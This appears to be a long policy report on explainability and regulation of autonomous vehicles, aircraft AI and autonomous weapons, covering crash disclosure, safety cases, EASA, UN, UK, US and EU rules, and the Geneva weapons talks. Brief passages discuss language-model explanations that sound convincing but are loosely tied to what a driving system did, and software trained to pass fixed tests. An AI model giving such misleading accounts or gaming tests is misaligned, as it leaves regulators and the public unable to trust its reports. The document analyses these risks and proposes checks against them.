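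Disclosure can also show that the software was not at fault. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that newly unredacted records suggest remote human operators were driving in at least two of the crashes. While the accounts were redacted, an outsider would naturally have attributed both crashes to the automated system. Engineers at other companies could have missed a lesson about remote driving that doesn't depend on how Tesla's software works.

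Security is the best reason to delay publication, because disclosing an unfixed vulnerability can cause harm within hours. It seldom justifies permanent secrecy, since the danger falls once the owner has fixed the vulnerability. Accounts of crashes rarely raise this problem.

A sensible compromise would be to require companies to publish a short reason for every serious crash and let them keep the design details confidential. For the two stopped Teslas, the reason could be "driver braked", "system braked for a detected object", "system stopped because the driver did not respond" or "unknown". None of these would help a competitor much. NHTSA would need the underlying data, and staff who can interpret it, to check the reason given.

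### What people want, and whether disclosure earns trust

In a nationally representative survey by Consumer Reports in January 2026, 89% of Americans said companies should have to tell regulators when their self-driving vehicles are involved in collisions or other dangerous incidents. The question was about regulators, so the result doesn't show how many people want to read the reports themselves or what they want explained. Respondents also didn't have to weigh reporting against any drawbacks. The interviews with Chinese robotaxi passengers give more detail about what people want explained, but they covered only 18 young people.

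An experiment on a different kind of system suggests that the amount of explanation matters. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec varied what students on an online course learned about the algorithm behind their grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Too much information removed that benefit. Explanations made no difference to students who got the grade they expected. If this holds for a taxi company, people most need an explanation after a surprise, and a short one may work better than a full technical report.

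Kizilcec measured how much people trusted the system, but not whether it deserved their trust. Disclosure makes trust more justified only if it helps people tell good systems from bad ones. Suppose 60% of people would ride with either of two taxi companies, although one crashes twice as often as the other. If honest crash records raise the figure to 75% for the safer company and cut it to 35% for the other, disclosure has worked. If both figures rise to 75%, the records have only reassured people, and more of them will ride with the more dangerous company. Researchers can't distinguish these results by surveying trust in a single company, so they would have to show people the records of both.

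## What civil certifiers and regulators require

A company usually has to persuade an authority that its driverless taxi is safe enough before the taxi can carry the public. Many regulators now expect a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor then looks for reasons to doubt the company's claims. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, notes that new United Nations rules for driverless vehicles emphasise safety cases and don't set a single pass mark for performance.

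### When an explanation counts as evidence

Engineers use most explanations to find faults, and those explanations don't need to appear in the safety case. Suppose a heat map suggests that the taxi brakes for the shadows of lamp posts. The engineers add pictures of such shadows to the training data, and in new tests the taxi no longer brakes for them. The safety case can cite those tests and leave out the heat map. If the heat map had been wrong, the engineers would have wasted time, but nobody would have been misled about the taxi's safety.

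An explanation becomes evidence when the company's conclusion depends on the explanation being true. This usually happens when the company has to use results from situations it has tested to argue about situations it hasn't. The table shows a short example of such an argument, with invented figures.

| Part of the argument | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The taxi gives way to people at every crossing without traffic lights in the city. | The two claims below |
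| Claim 1 | At the kinds of crossing tested, it fails to give way less than once in 1,000 encounters. | 3,000 independent encounters without a failure |
| Claim 2 | It brakes because it detects a person, so it will do the same at other kinds of crossing. | Engineers erased the person from 500 recordings, and the taxi no longer braked. |

An assessor would challenge claim 1 by asking how the engineers chose the encounters, whether the same software release was used in all of them, and how many trials were thrown out as invalid. She would also check who was crossing. If only 60 of the encounters involved a wheelchair user, the tests can't rule out a failure rate of about 5% for wheelchair users.

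For claim 2, erasing the person shows that the taxi needs to detect a person before it brakes, but it may also need to detect something else. If all 500 recordings came from crossings with fresh white stripes, the taxi may brake only for a person near stripes. The assessor would ask the engineers to erase the stripes and leave the person. If the taxi then drove on in 40 of the 500 recordings, claim 2 would be false, and the company would have to retrain the software or keep its taxis away from crossings with worn paint.

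A little arithmetic shows how much depends on claim 2. Suppose 5% of the crossings the taxi meets are of a kind that nobody tested. If r is the failure rate at the tested kinds and s is the rate at the others, the overall rate is

0.95r + 0.05s

The tests put an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on r, but no limit on s. If the explanation is right, s is the same as r. If it is wrong, s might be one in 10. An assessor who is 90% sure of the explanation should expect about 1.5 failures per 1,000 encounters, 50% more than the company claims. If she is only 50% sure, she should expect about 3.5. More tests at crossings with fresh stripes wouldn't reduce her estimate much. The company's best reply is usually to test the other crossings, so that it can rely on measurements instead of the explanation. It needs the explanation most for situations too rare or dangerous to stage.

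Companies also rely on explanations when they claim to have fixed a fault. Waymo's explanation of its first school-bus failures could be entirely true without showing that the fix was enough, and a remote assistant's wrong answer later led to another such failure. An assessor should therefore ask what else could cause the same failure.

When a system makes a decision by following explicit rules, an assessor can read those rules. Neural networks are harder to assess, and aviation regulators have spent several years working out what to accept.

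### How EASA divides explainability

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. Neural networks don't fit this method well because their behaviour depends largely on data rather than written instructions (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), so an engineer can't point to the line of code that recognises a runway. That 2021 paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, was written by a group that includes certification specialists from Airbus, Thales and the French railway SNCF. It lists explainability as one of seven main challenges. A good explanation wouldn't solve some of the others, such as data quality and the difficulty of writing a full specification.

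Of the regulators discussed here, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out the most detailed guidance on explanations. The second issue of its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper* (EASA, 2024) covers two levels of AI. Level 1 systems assist a person, while Level 2 systems work in a team with a person and can make decisions automatically under human oversight. The agency treats explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time.

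It then divides explainability in two. "Development and post-operations" explainability is for engineers, certifiers and investigators, and comes under AI assurance, the work of showing that developers built the system properly. "Operational" explainability is for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and comes under human factors. One of the paper's worked cases is a visual landing guidance system, which uses a camera to help find the runway. For such a system, the division might look like this:

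| Recipient | When | What they might need |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and certifiers | Before approval | Which parts of the image the runway detection depends on |
| Investigators | After a flight | Recorded images, outputs and warnings, detailed enough to reconstruct the approach |
| Pilots | During the approach | Whether the system has found the runway, and how far to rely on it |

The division makes sense because each kind of explanation needs its own test. An engineer can check a claim about the image by altering the image, but only pilots in a realistic cockpit can show whether a warning helps them. Without the division, a company with a thorough technical explanation might give pilots a simplified copy and assume that was enough.

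Under EASA's objectives for explaining a system to engineers and certifiers, the applicant first lists who needs an explanation and what for, then documents the methods that will provide it. The system should also give a confidence level for its outputs, monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for, and record enough data for people to explain its behaviour afterwards.

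The agency sets objectives for the relevance, level of detail and timing of explanations given to end users. A relevant explanation lets the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. "Runway edges unclear" meets this test because a pilot can check this by looking out of the window, while a list of the network's strongest internal signals doesn't. The level of detail should suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and how much people generally trust the system. The applicant must also decide when the explanation will be available, considering the urgency of the situation and the message's effect on the user's work. Users should be able to ask for more detail when they need it, and the applicant must ensure that explanations are valid.

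The timing objective affects how much a landing system can tell the pilot during an approach. An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second on the usual three-degree slope descends about 3.7 metres every second. From a height of 60 metres, it reaches the runway in about 16 seconds, and the pilot has to decide whether to abandon the landing well before that. She has time for a short warning, but anything longer has to wait until the aircraft has landed or climbed away.

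EASA leaves it to the applicant to propose the right content, detail and timing for each system's explanations. This is sensible because the same time limit wouldn't suit both a landing aid and a maintenance planning tool. But without a fixed threshold, the assessor needs enough expertise to judge whether the proposed delay suits the task or is merely convenient for the applicant. Experiments with pilots would give her better grounds for that judgement than the applicant's own reasoning.

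The agency also recognises that engineers may never fully explain a network. Its guidance includes "safety risk mitigation" for the remaining uncertainty, which could mean a conventional backup system or a monitor that limits what the network can do. EASA reports that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, which reasons with explicit facts and rules. This partly supports Rudin's view that developers should consider readable models first, at least when they must satisfy a strict certifier.

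The concept paper is not binding. EASA describes it as a basis for later rules, and applicants can use it in the meantime to prepare for approval. The agency opened a consultation on draft specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, but the draft is not binding either, so applicants have had to settle the details with EASA project by project. The second issue of the paper also leaves Level 3, "advanced automation", to a later document. A driverless taxi that brakes without human approval would be closest to Level 3, so EASA's most detailed advice does not cover the systems that act most independently.

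### European roads as a laboratory

The EU regulates driverless vehicles through type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation 2022/1426 was the EU's first framework for the type approval of automated driving systems.

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how the regulation deals with systems that officials can't fully inspect. It starts from three kinds of opacity described by the sociologist Jenna Burrell. A company may keep its software secret, officials may lack the skill to understand it, or the software may be too large and complex for anyone to follow. Eriksson adds a fourth, which is behaviour that emerges only when the vehicle interacts with an open environment. Even an expert with all the taxi's source code couldn't tell from it how van drivers will respond to the taxi's braking, or how the taxi will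 respond to them.

Eriksson identifies three changes in how regulators work. They limit automated driving to an operating domain. They use scenarios to test how the whole system behaves, instead of examining how each component works. And they rely more on road tests and on surveillance after the vehicle reaches the market, so there is no longer a clear boundary between testing a vehicle and using it. In his view, the public have become subjects in a continuously extended laboratory. The approval process never resolves the uncertainty, and regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after approval.

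An authority could therefore approve the company's taxi without knowing how its network recognises a pedestrian. Testing the taxi's whole behaviour can reveal faults in how its parts interact, an advantage that Eriksson's criticism can obscure. Braking may depend on the camera, the prediction software and the brakes together, and an inspector who understood each part could still miss a fault in how they interact. The Uber crash in Arizona involved faults of this kind.

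His objection to the experiment is harder to answer. Regulators monitor medicines after approval too, but a patient knows that she is taking one. The woman at the crossing hasn't agreed to help anyone learn how the taxi behaves. Monitoring also protects people only if it leads to quick changes. If the taxi starts to brake late in October and the authority reads the company's report in March, pedestrians have been at risk for five months. Eriksson argues about how the regulation is designed and doesn't measure how many people the arrangement harms, or whether requiring inspectable software would harm fewer.

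### The United Nations rules

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted worldwide rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. According to AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, members approved identical rules in two votes, under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a taxi approved in one can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The version under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and the version under the 1998 agreement is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries have to write into their own law. Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*,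 2026).

Neither version had taken effect by late November 2026. A UN official told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, and Britain's government also expects early 2027. The Emirati news agency WAM instead reported a wait of about a month in *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system, a documented way of finding and controlling risks throughout the company. They must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and write a safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task. They must also monitor the vehicles in use and report on their performance. WAM adds that the vehicles must store safety-relevant data for oversight and drive at least as well as a competent human.

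At a meeting in March, a Japanese official who helped lead the work said the drafts relied on these processes more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. An explanation could therefore count as evidence, since a company can include one in its safety case. This approach also gives the assessor wide discretion. One authority might accept claim 2 about the crossings after a few edited recordings, while another might reject it. Under the 1958 agreement, the more lenient authority's approval would be valid in every member country.

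A shared guide could reduce that risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that covers what evidence manufacturers should supply and is meant to get authorities to apply the rules in the same way. The working group planned to discuss a revised version in September. Whether a company needs to show that its explanations are faithful may depend more on this guide than on the regulation.

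### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which they will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Department for Transport published a draft with ten principles on 17 June 2026, in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The fifth is that self-driving vehicles should behave predictably. This includes behaving in a way that other road users understand and clearly signalling what the vehicle will do.

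This principle applies more directly to the woman at the crossing than any other road rule discussed here, but the draft doesn't specify who has to find the vehicle predictable, or how soon. It can also conflict with the third principle, on responding to hazards, when the taxi brakes hard for a child the van driver can't see. Assessors will need guidance on whether such a stop counts against the company.

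The department left explainability out of the principles because it thinks other parts of the regulatory system can deal with it better. It says the same about cyber security and refers readers to an earlier document for its plans on that, but it points to no such document for explainability. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted the list of behaviours particular to self-driving vehicles to include transparent decision-making, but the department adopted only two from that list, on staying within authorised limits and adapting to the territory.

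The draft requires vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than that of the average driver. Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department replied that this would need far more driving than early British services will provide, and that collision figures arrive too late to help with an authorisation. It therefore based the principles on behaviour that assessors can test.

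British driving-test and vehicle-approval officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. They intend to use it first to assess applications for commercial pilot schemes. Dutch officials are considering a similar idea for automated lane keeping, where the benchmark would be a driver good enough to enter the national training programme for examiners.

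Examiners have long experience of judging whether a driver signals in time or leaves enough room. But a human driving test works partly because people's abilities tend to go together. If a learner gives way properly at ten crossings, the examiner can assume the learner will recognise an eleventh, even if half its paint is gone. The examiner can't assume this about the taxi without knowing something about what its software responds to. An examiner in the back seat is also badly placed to judge the fifth principle, so the assessment should include people outside the vehicle.

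The government's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), gave people until 9 September to respond. In October, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology trade association techUK, reported that officials would now analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. techUK supports principles based on behaviour and asked for a public guide showing which part of the system covers each concern, so that people don't assume a topic missing from the principles is unprotected. Such a guide would be particularly useful for explainability.

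Lawyers who act for injured people want the statement itself to cover more. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object that the draft doesn't expressly address data collection or monitoring. The department would answer that other rules will cover them. Those rules matter to anyone with a claim because insurers will need vehicle data to establish whether a person or the system was driving, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). techUK expected the consultation on the wider framework around the turn of the year.

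### American plans for behavioural competencies

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, without prior federal approval. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that he wants those standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can know with certainty whether a vehicle meets them. A safety case can't give that certainty, because its success depends on what an assessor thinks of the argument.

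NHTSA therefore plans to identify behavioural competencies and a repeatable test for each one. A test of giving way at a crossing, for example, might specify approach speeds and pedestrian movements that any laboratory could reproduce. The agency also intends to choose measurements that predict and track safety for each competency. A manufacturer would pass or fail based on what the vehicle does, regardless of why.

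A fixed test is clear and fair, but a company can train its software on it. Testers could vary the conditions and publish only their range, though this would somewhat reduce the certainty that Morrison promises. They could also ask for the logged reason for each stop and compare it with what was in front of the taxi.

The plan is at an early stage. NHTSA had scheduled a first request for comments for October 2026, but Legal 500's summary of the agency's work in mid-November doesn't mention one, though it lists a workshop on automated driving for the start of December. Morrison hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a $5 million consortium that will gather data for the new performance standards. It started in July 2026 and will run for three years, so NHTSA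 may have to write the rules before the consortium finishes.

Meanwhile, NHTSA is adjusting its conditions company by company. In July it allowed Zoox, which makes robotaxis, to deploy vehicles that don't comply with parts of eight federal standards. NHTSA can set the terms on which they operate through authorisations that may expand as the technology matures. This arrangement fits Eriksson's description of European rules, in which regulators keep making adjustments after deployment. The US may also move closer to the UN's approach. According to Mondaq, the transportation secretary has asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing alongside the new vehicle standards.

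### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, contains the most explicit duties to explain, which apply mainly to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as selecting job applicants or assessing credit, or because it is a safety component of a product that European safety law already covers.

| Article | What it requires | What it would mean for the taxi |
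|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers must make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. Instructions must cover its abilities, limits and foreseeable risks. | The software's maker would tell the fleet company where the taxi performs badly and how to read its alerts. |
| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system effectively. They must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop it, and be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. | The remote operator would need understandable alerts and a way to bring the taxi to a safe stop. |
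| 86 | A person significantly affected by certain decisions can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. | The injured van driver would have a right to ask why the taxi stopped. |

The third column is hypothetical, because the Act doesn't apply these articles directly to road vehicles or aircraft, which remain under their existing laws. When the European Commission writes new rules under those laws for AI safety components, it has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Articles 13 and 14. The requirements in those two articles could therefore apply to the taxi through a future change to vehicle law, or to a landing system through aviation rules. The Commission would still have to decide what "effective oversight" means for a vehicle that has to brake before any remote operator could react.

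Article 86 isn't among the requirements the Commission must take into account. It covers only decisions an organisation makes using a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes safety components for managing road traffic, but Article 86 excludes that category. The article wouldn't help the van driver, but it might help one of the company's remote operators if her employer dismissed her because of an AI system's rating of her work, since the list includes employment.

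According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same classification of systems as high-risk, so it will be of little use until the classification takes effect.

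### Mandating explanations or regulating performance

Some researchers, including Marco Sanchi, want the law to require explainability. According to guidance from the University of York, existing rules, including the "right to explanation" in European data protection law, are too general for autonomous driving because they don't specify what each technology must provide or to whom. A more specific law could require, for instance, that an operator receive the reason for a stop within two seconds. The wording and the interface also matter, according to the guidance, as well as the quality of the data.

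Supporters of performance rules prefer to specify what a vehicle must achieve and let its makers choose the method. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads safe autonomy research at the University of Warwick, welcomes the UN rules in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) because they set uniform performance requirements for any technology. A rule that favoured readable software could become obsolete, or keep out a safer system that nobody can fully explain. Suppose the explainable version of a taxi injured 12 people per 100 million miles and the opaque version injured 10. For a fleet that drives 50 million miles a year, a law requiring the explainable version would result in one extra injury a year. Engineers might offset this by finding faults sooner in the explainable taxi, but nobody could assume that without evidence.

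A badly written mandate might not produce true explanations. A company could add a language model that describes each manoeuvre convincingly, but the experiments on driving models show that such text can be only loosely connected to the driving. A regulator could prevent this by staging stops whose causes it knows and can remove, then checking whether the explanations match those causes. The rule would then require a measurable result and let the company choose how to achieve it, as supporters of performance rules want.

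Even with good performance rules, the injured van driver has no way to learn why the taxi stopped in front of him. The UN's requirement to store safety-relevant data helps him only if he or his insurer can get access to the data and someone independent can interpret it. A law could give him that access without requiring the company to replace its neural network with a simpler model. The company would have to keep a reliable log and answer questions about it, which should have little effect on how safely the taxi drives.

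## Predictability and explanation in rules on autonomous weapons

The law of armed conflict requires someone to judge each attack before it happens, whereas a regulator can approve a driverless taxi once and then monitor its performance over millions of journeys. The person judging an attack therefore has to foresee what the weapon will do. This is harder with an autonomous weapon because, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, it can select and attack a target without an operator stepping in.

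A commander must distinguish civilians from fighters and direct attacks only at military targets. Under the rule of proportionality, she must not attack if the civilian harm she expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage she anticipates. She must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and choosing a weapon that will do less harm to civilians.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties, refers to harm that "may be expected", so a commander is judged on what she could foresee, not on how the attack turned out. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected from the information available. Under the treaty, an attack is also indiscriminate if its effects can't be limited as the law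 requires.

### One attack decision

Suppose a commander learns that four rocket launchers will cross a valley tonight on a road that civilian trucks also use. She has eight small drones that can search an area, recognise launchers and destroy them without further approval from her.

| Step | Legal question | What she must know about the drones | What she must know about the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
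| Identify the target | Will the attack be directed at military targets? | What the drones treat as a launcher | Which civilian vehicles look similar |
| Estimate civilian harm | How many civilians might the attack kill or injure? | How often the drones mistake such vehicles for launchers, and how far the blast reaches | How many vehicles and people will be there |
| Weigh harm against advantage | Would the harm be excessive? | How many launchers the drones will probably destroy | What the launchers would do if they got through |
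| Take precautions | Would another weapon, time or place do less harm? | Whether the drones reliably obey limits on area, time and number of attacks | When the road is emptiest |
| Launch and watch | Does she have to cancel the attack? | Whether a recall command works, and how quickly | Whether civilians have arrived, or the enemy is jamming the radio |

Suppose 200 civilian trucks will pass during the night and the drones examine each vehicle once. They recognise 95% of launchers and mistake 0.5% of civilian trucks for launchers. The commander should expect them to destroy 3.8 of the four launchers (4 × 0.95) and one civilian truck (200 × 0.005). If she knows the launchers will cross between three and four in the morning, when only 20 trucks pass, she can restrict the search to that hour and expect to hit 0.1 civilian trucks (20 × 0.005). The law sets no number for how many trucks would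 be excessive, but she needs an estimate to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

Her estimate is only as accurate as the tests behind it. Suppose 20 of the 200 trucks carry drainpipes, which look like launch tubes, and the drones mistake 10% of those trucks for launchers. The expected number of civilian trucks hit over the whole night rises to 2.9 (20 × 0.1 + 180 × 0.005). If the testers never tried a truck with pipes, her estimate would be about a third of that.

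The commander can also limit the harm without predicting it any better. If she sends four drones that can each strike once, they can directly hit at most four vehicles, whatever they mistake for a launcher.

### The Red Cross proposal

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that most of the states calling for a treaty at a United Nations meeting in May 2025 wanted a strict ban on unpredictable systems. Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called in November 2026 for a ban on systems that people can't adequately understand, predict or control.

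In August 2026, the ICRC submitted a further paper to government experts meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges them to keep a draft paragraph that prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also defends a separate paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In the ICRC's view, the two paragraphs together implement the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

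This wording is narrower than the 2021 proposal, which would have banned a weapon if nobody could sufficiently explain its effects. Under the draft that the ICRC defended in 2026, the ban depends only on whether people can anticipate and limit the effects. Explainability is a supporting requirement that states could delete without changing the ban.

The ICRC also wants two additions that would leave commanders with less to predict. One would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law, including by attacking soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The other would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers can drop them off and become an ordinary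 bus again before the weapon strikes, whereas a tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object that quickly. The rocket launchers in the valley would meet this condition, though the condition wouldn't stop the drones from mistaking a truck for a launcher.

### How unpredictable is too unpredictable

The ICRC itself holds that every autonomous weapon has some unpredictable effects, so a ban on unpredictable ones needs a threshold. Artillery suggests where it might lie. If half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aiming point, nobody can say where the next one will fall, but the gunner knows the usual spread and can keep it well away from a school. Similarly, a commander who can't foresee what each drone will do may still be able to put reliable limits on what a group of drones will do, but not if nobody knows how often they make mistakes in the conditions she faces.

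The experts in Geneva argued about whether the text should say "adequately" predictable. In August, the group's Dutch chair suggested removing the word because it was ambiguous. Türkiye's delegate objected that absolute predictability is not realistic for systems that learn, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate added that without the word, the text could require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system. Australia's delegate said a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its effects within the law.

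Australia's approach makes sense because the predictability required would depend on the attack. A commander needs to know much less about a weapon that searches for warships in an empty stretch of sea than about one that searches for targets in a market town. But each state would decide for itself how much predictability is enough, and an army in a hurry may accept a low standard.

The person deciding whether to use the weapon is the one who needs to predict what it will do. According to United Nations transcripts, the United Kingdom asked in the same debate that a system's behaviour be explainable to those who decide whether to develop and use it. An engineer may know about the drainpipes, but that doesn't protect anyone in the valley unless the commander knows too. If the *Galić* test considers only the information available to the commander, a state could shield her from blame by telling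 her very little. The rules therefore also need to require states to test weapons and pass on the results.

An army could measure predictability by testing its commanders together with the weapon. Each commander would study 100 simulated missions and, for each one, give a range that she is 90% sure will contain the number of civilian vehicles the drones hit. If about 90 of her ranges contain the true number, she can anticipate the weapon's effects. If only 60 do, she can't, even if the drones rarely make mistakes. The ranges also have to be narrow enough to use, because "between 0 and 50" might always be right but wouldn't help her judge proportionality.

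The value of such a test depends on how closely the simulation resembles the war. Mexico's delegate wanted testing conditions that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. The chair said the wording had changed over time to confine tests to simulations, so that no battlefield would become a testing ground. This protects civilians from experiments, but no simulation run before the war can include every way an enemy might deceive the drones. An enemy who learns what they look for can disguise a launcher as a bus, or make a bus look like a launcher.

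### Whether opacity can itself break the law

Kwik and van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic Fog of War*, accept that the law of armed conflict does not regulate opaque AI directly. They argue that armies want to automate complex tasks in changing surroundings, and that developers of such systems tend to turn to models that perform well but that nobody can follow. These models' behaviour is hard to predict and explain. They examine what this means for legal duties during development, before deployment and after it, and conclude that using a fully opaque system could break the law because it would prevent people from meeting key requirements.

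An opaque system makes each of these stages harder, even though no rule mentions opacity. In the case of the drones in the valley, a lawyer reviewing the design has to judge when using them would be illegal. The commander has to estimate how many civilians they will harm. If the drones destroy a truck full of pipes, an investigator has to find out whether anybody should have foreseen it.

One reply, close to Wood's case for prediction over explanation, is that test results can give a commander everything she needs. This is true only if the tests covered the conditions she faces, and militaries at war regularly use weapons in places where nobody tested them. Kwik and van Engers's argument is therefore stronger for weapons used in new or changing conditions than for a well-tested weapon with a narrow task.

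Kwik and van Engers argue that a commander who understands too little about a weapon can't carry out her other duties. The American delegation argued in Geneva that the law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, but this doesn't refute Kwik and van Engers, because they don't claim that it does.

A commander can sometimes limit the harm from a system she doesn't understand. If she sends it for half an hour into an area of sea that she knows contains only enemy warships, she can be confident that it won't hit civilians, however its software works. Not understanding a system would then make some uses of it illegal, but not the weapon itself, which is a good reason to regulate the circumstances of use as well as the design.

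Russia's delegate claimed in September that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war. If an opaque weapon hit fewer civilians than soldiers would, the duty to take precautions would favour using it. But a commander could rely on that advantage only with good evidence that it would hold in the attack she was planning.

After an attack, investigators may need good records more than a readable model, as in the Uber inquiry. But if a drone mistook a truck carrying pipes for a launcher, its log might show only that it had classified the truck as a launcher. To prevent another such mistake, the army would need to know that the pipes were the reason.

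### National reviews and tests

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't mention predictability, but reviewers can't make that determination without knowing what the weapon will do. Article 36 binds only parties to the protocol, which do not include the United States or Türkiye. Ukraine's delegate pointed out in Geneva that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties have none.

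The United States has some of the most explicit national rules. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires realistic testing to show that these weapons function as anticipated against enemies who adapt. A weapon must also complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain further input from an operator. Operators must have an interface they can readily understand. The American military thus already requires something very close to predictability, although American diplomats resisted putting the term into an international text.

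The directive also requires new tests after changes to a system, including changes caused by machine learning. In Geneva, states disagreed about which changes should trigger another legal review. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, covered any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon finds and attacks targets or on its anticipated effects. The United Kingdom preferred the word "material", which it said was more familiar to legal reviewers. The United States wanted to limit new reviews to changes that could make every use of the weapon illegal or substantially alter the circumstances in which its use is legal.

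All of these thresholds are hard to apply because somebody has to estimate a change's impact before anyone has tested it. Waymo's school-bus fault shows how easily engineers can miss a change's effects. A safer rule would be to run a standard set of tests after every change and use the results to decide whether the lawyers need to repeat their review.

### What the Geneva drafts kept and dropped

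The experts spent three years on a list of elements for a possible international instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Their wording on prediction and explanation changed several times in the last nine months. The chair circulated a new version on 5 June 2026, and the ICRC's paper describes the wording in the July draft report.

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 | Final report, September 2026 |
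|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Kept | Probably kept in some form |
| Predictability and reliability | Neither word appears, but users must be able to anticipate the effects adequately | The weapon must find, select and attack targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way | Dropped |
| Traceability and explainability | Neither word appears | Required | Dropped |
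| Understanding | States should ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limits and effects, through tests and training | Kept, with tests in realistic and variable conditions | It must be possible to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects |
| Legal reviews | Required for new weapons and significant changes | Kept | Kept |

The four disputed terms had appeared in earlier versions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked the experts to restore them before they reappeared in the June text. Pakistan's delegate then gave the clearest argument for keeping them: a commander can judge a weapon's anticipated effects only if she can foresee its behaviour (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability), and nobody can investigate an attack afterwards or hold anyone accountable for it without traceability and explainability. Ukraine,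 which was at war at the time, also wanted to keep predictability and reliability, saying that any responsible user would want them.

Russia's delegate said it was unclear what the terms meant and how states would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates also said there were no agreed definitions. That was a fair complaint about "traceable" in particular. Some delegates linked the word to finding out who was responsible, but the United Kingdom said that in technical use it means being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind an AI system's output. The United Kingdom suggested referring only to explainability.

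On 3 September, the chair presented a compromise that kept the disputed terms but clarified them. It also weakened the wording on understanding. According to United Nations transcripts, he explained that nobody can guarantee that a person will understand something, so states would only have to ensure that it "can be understood". A state could meet that requirement with a good manual even if its commanders never read it, although the separate duty to train them would help if they received the training.

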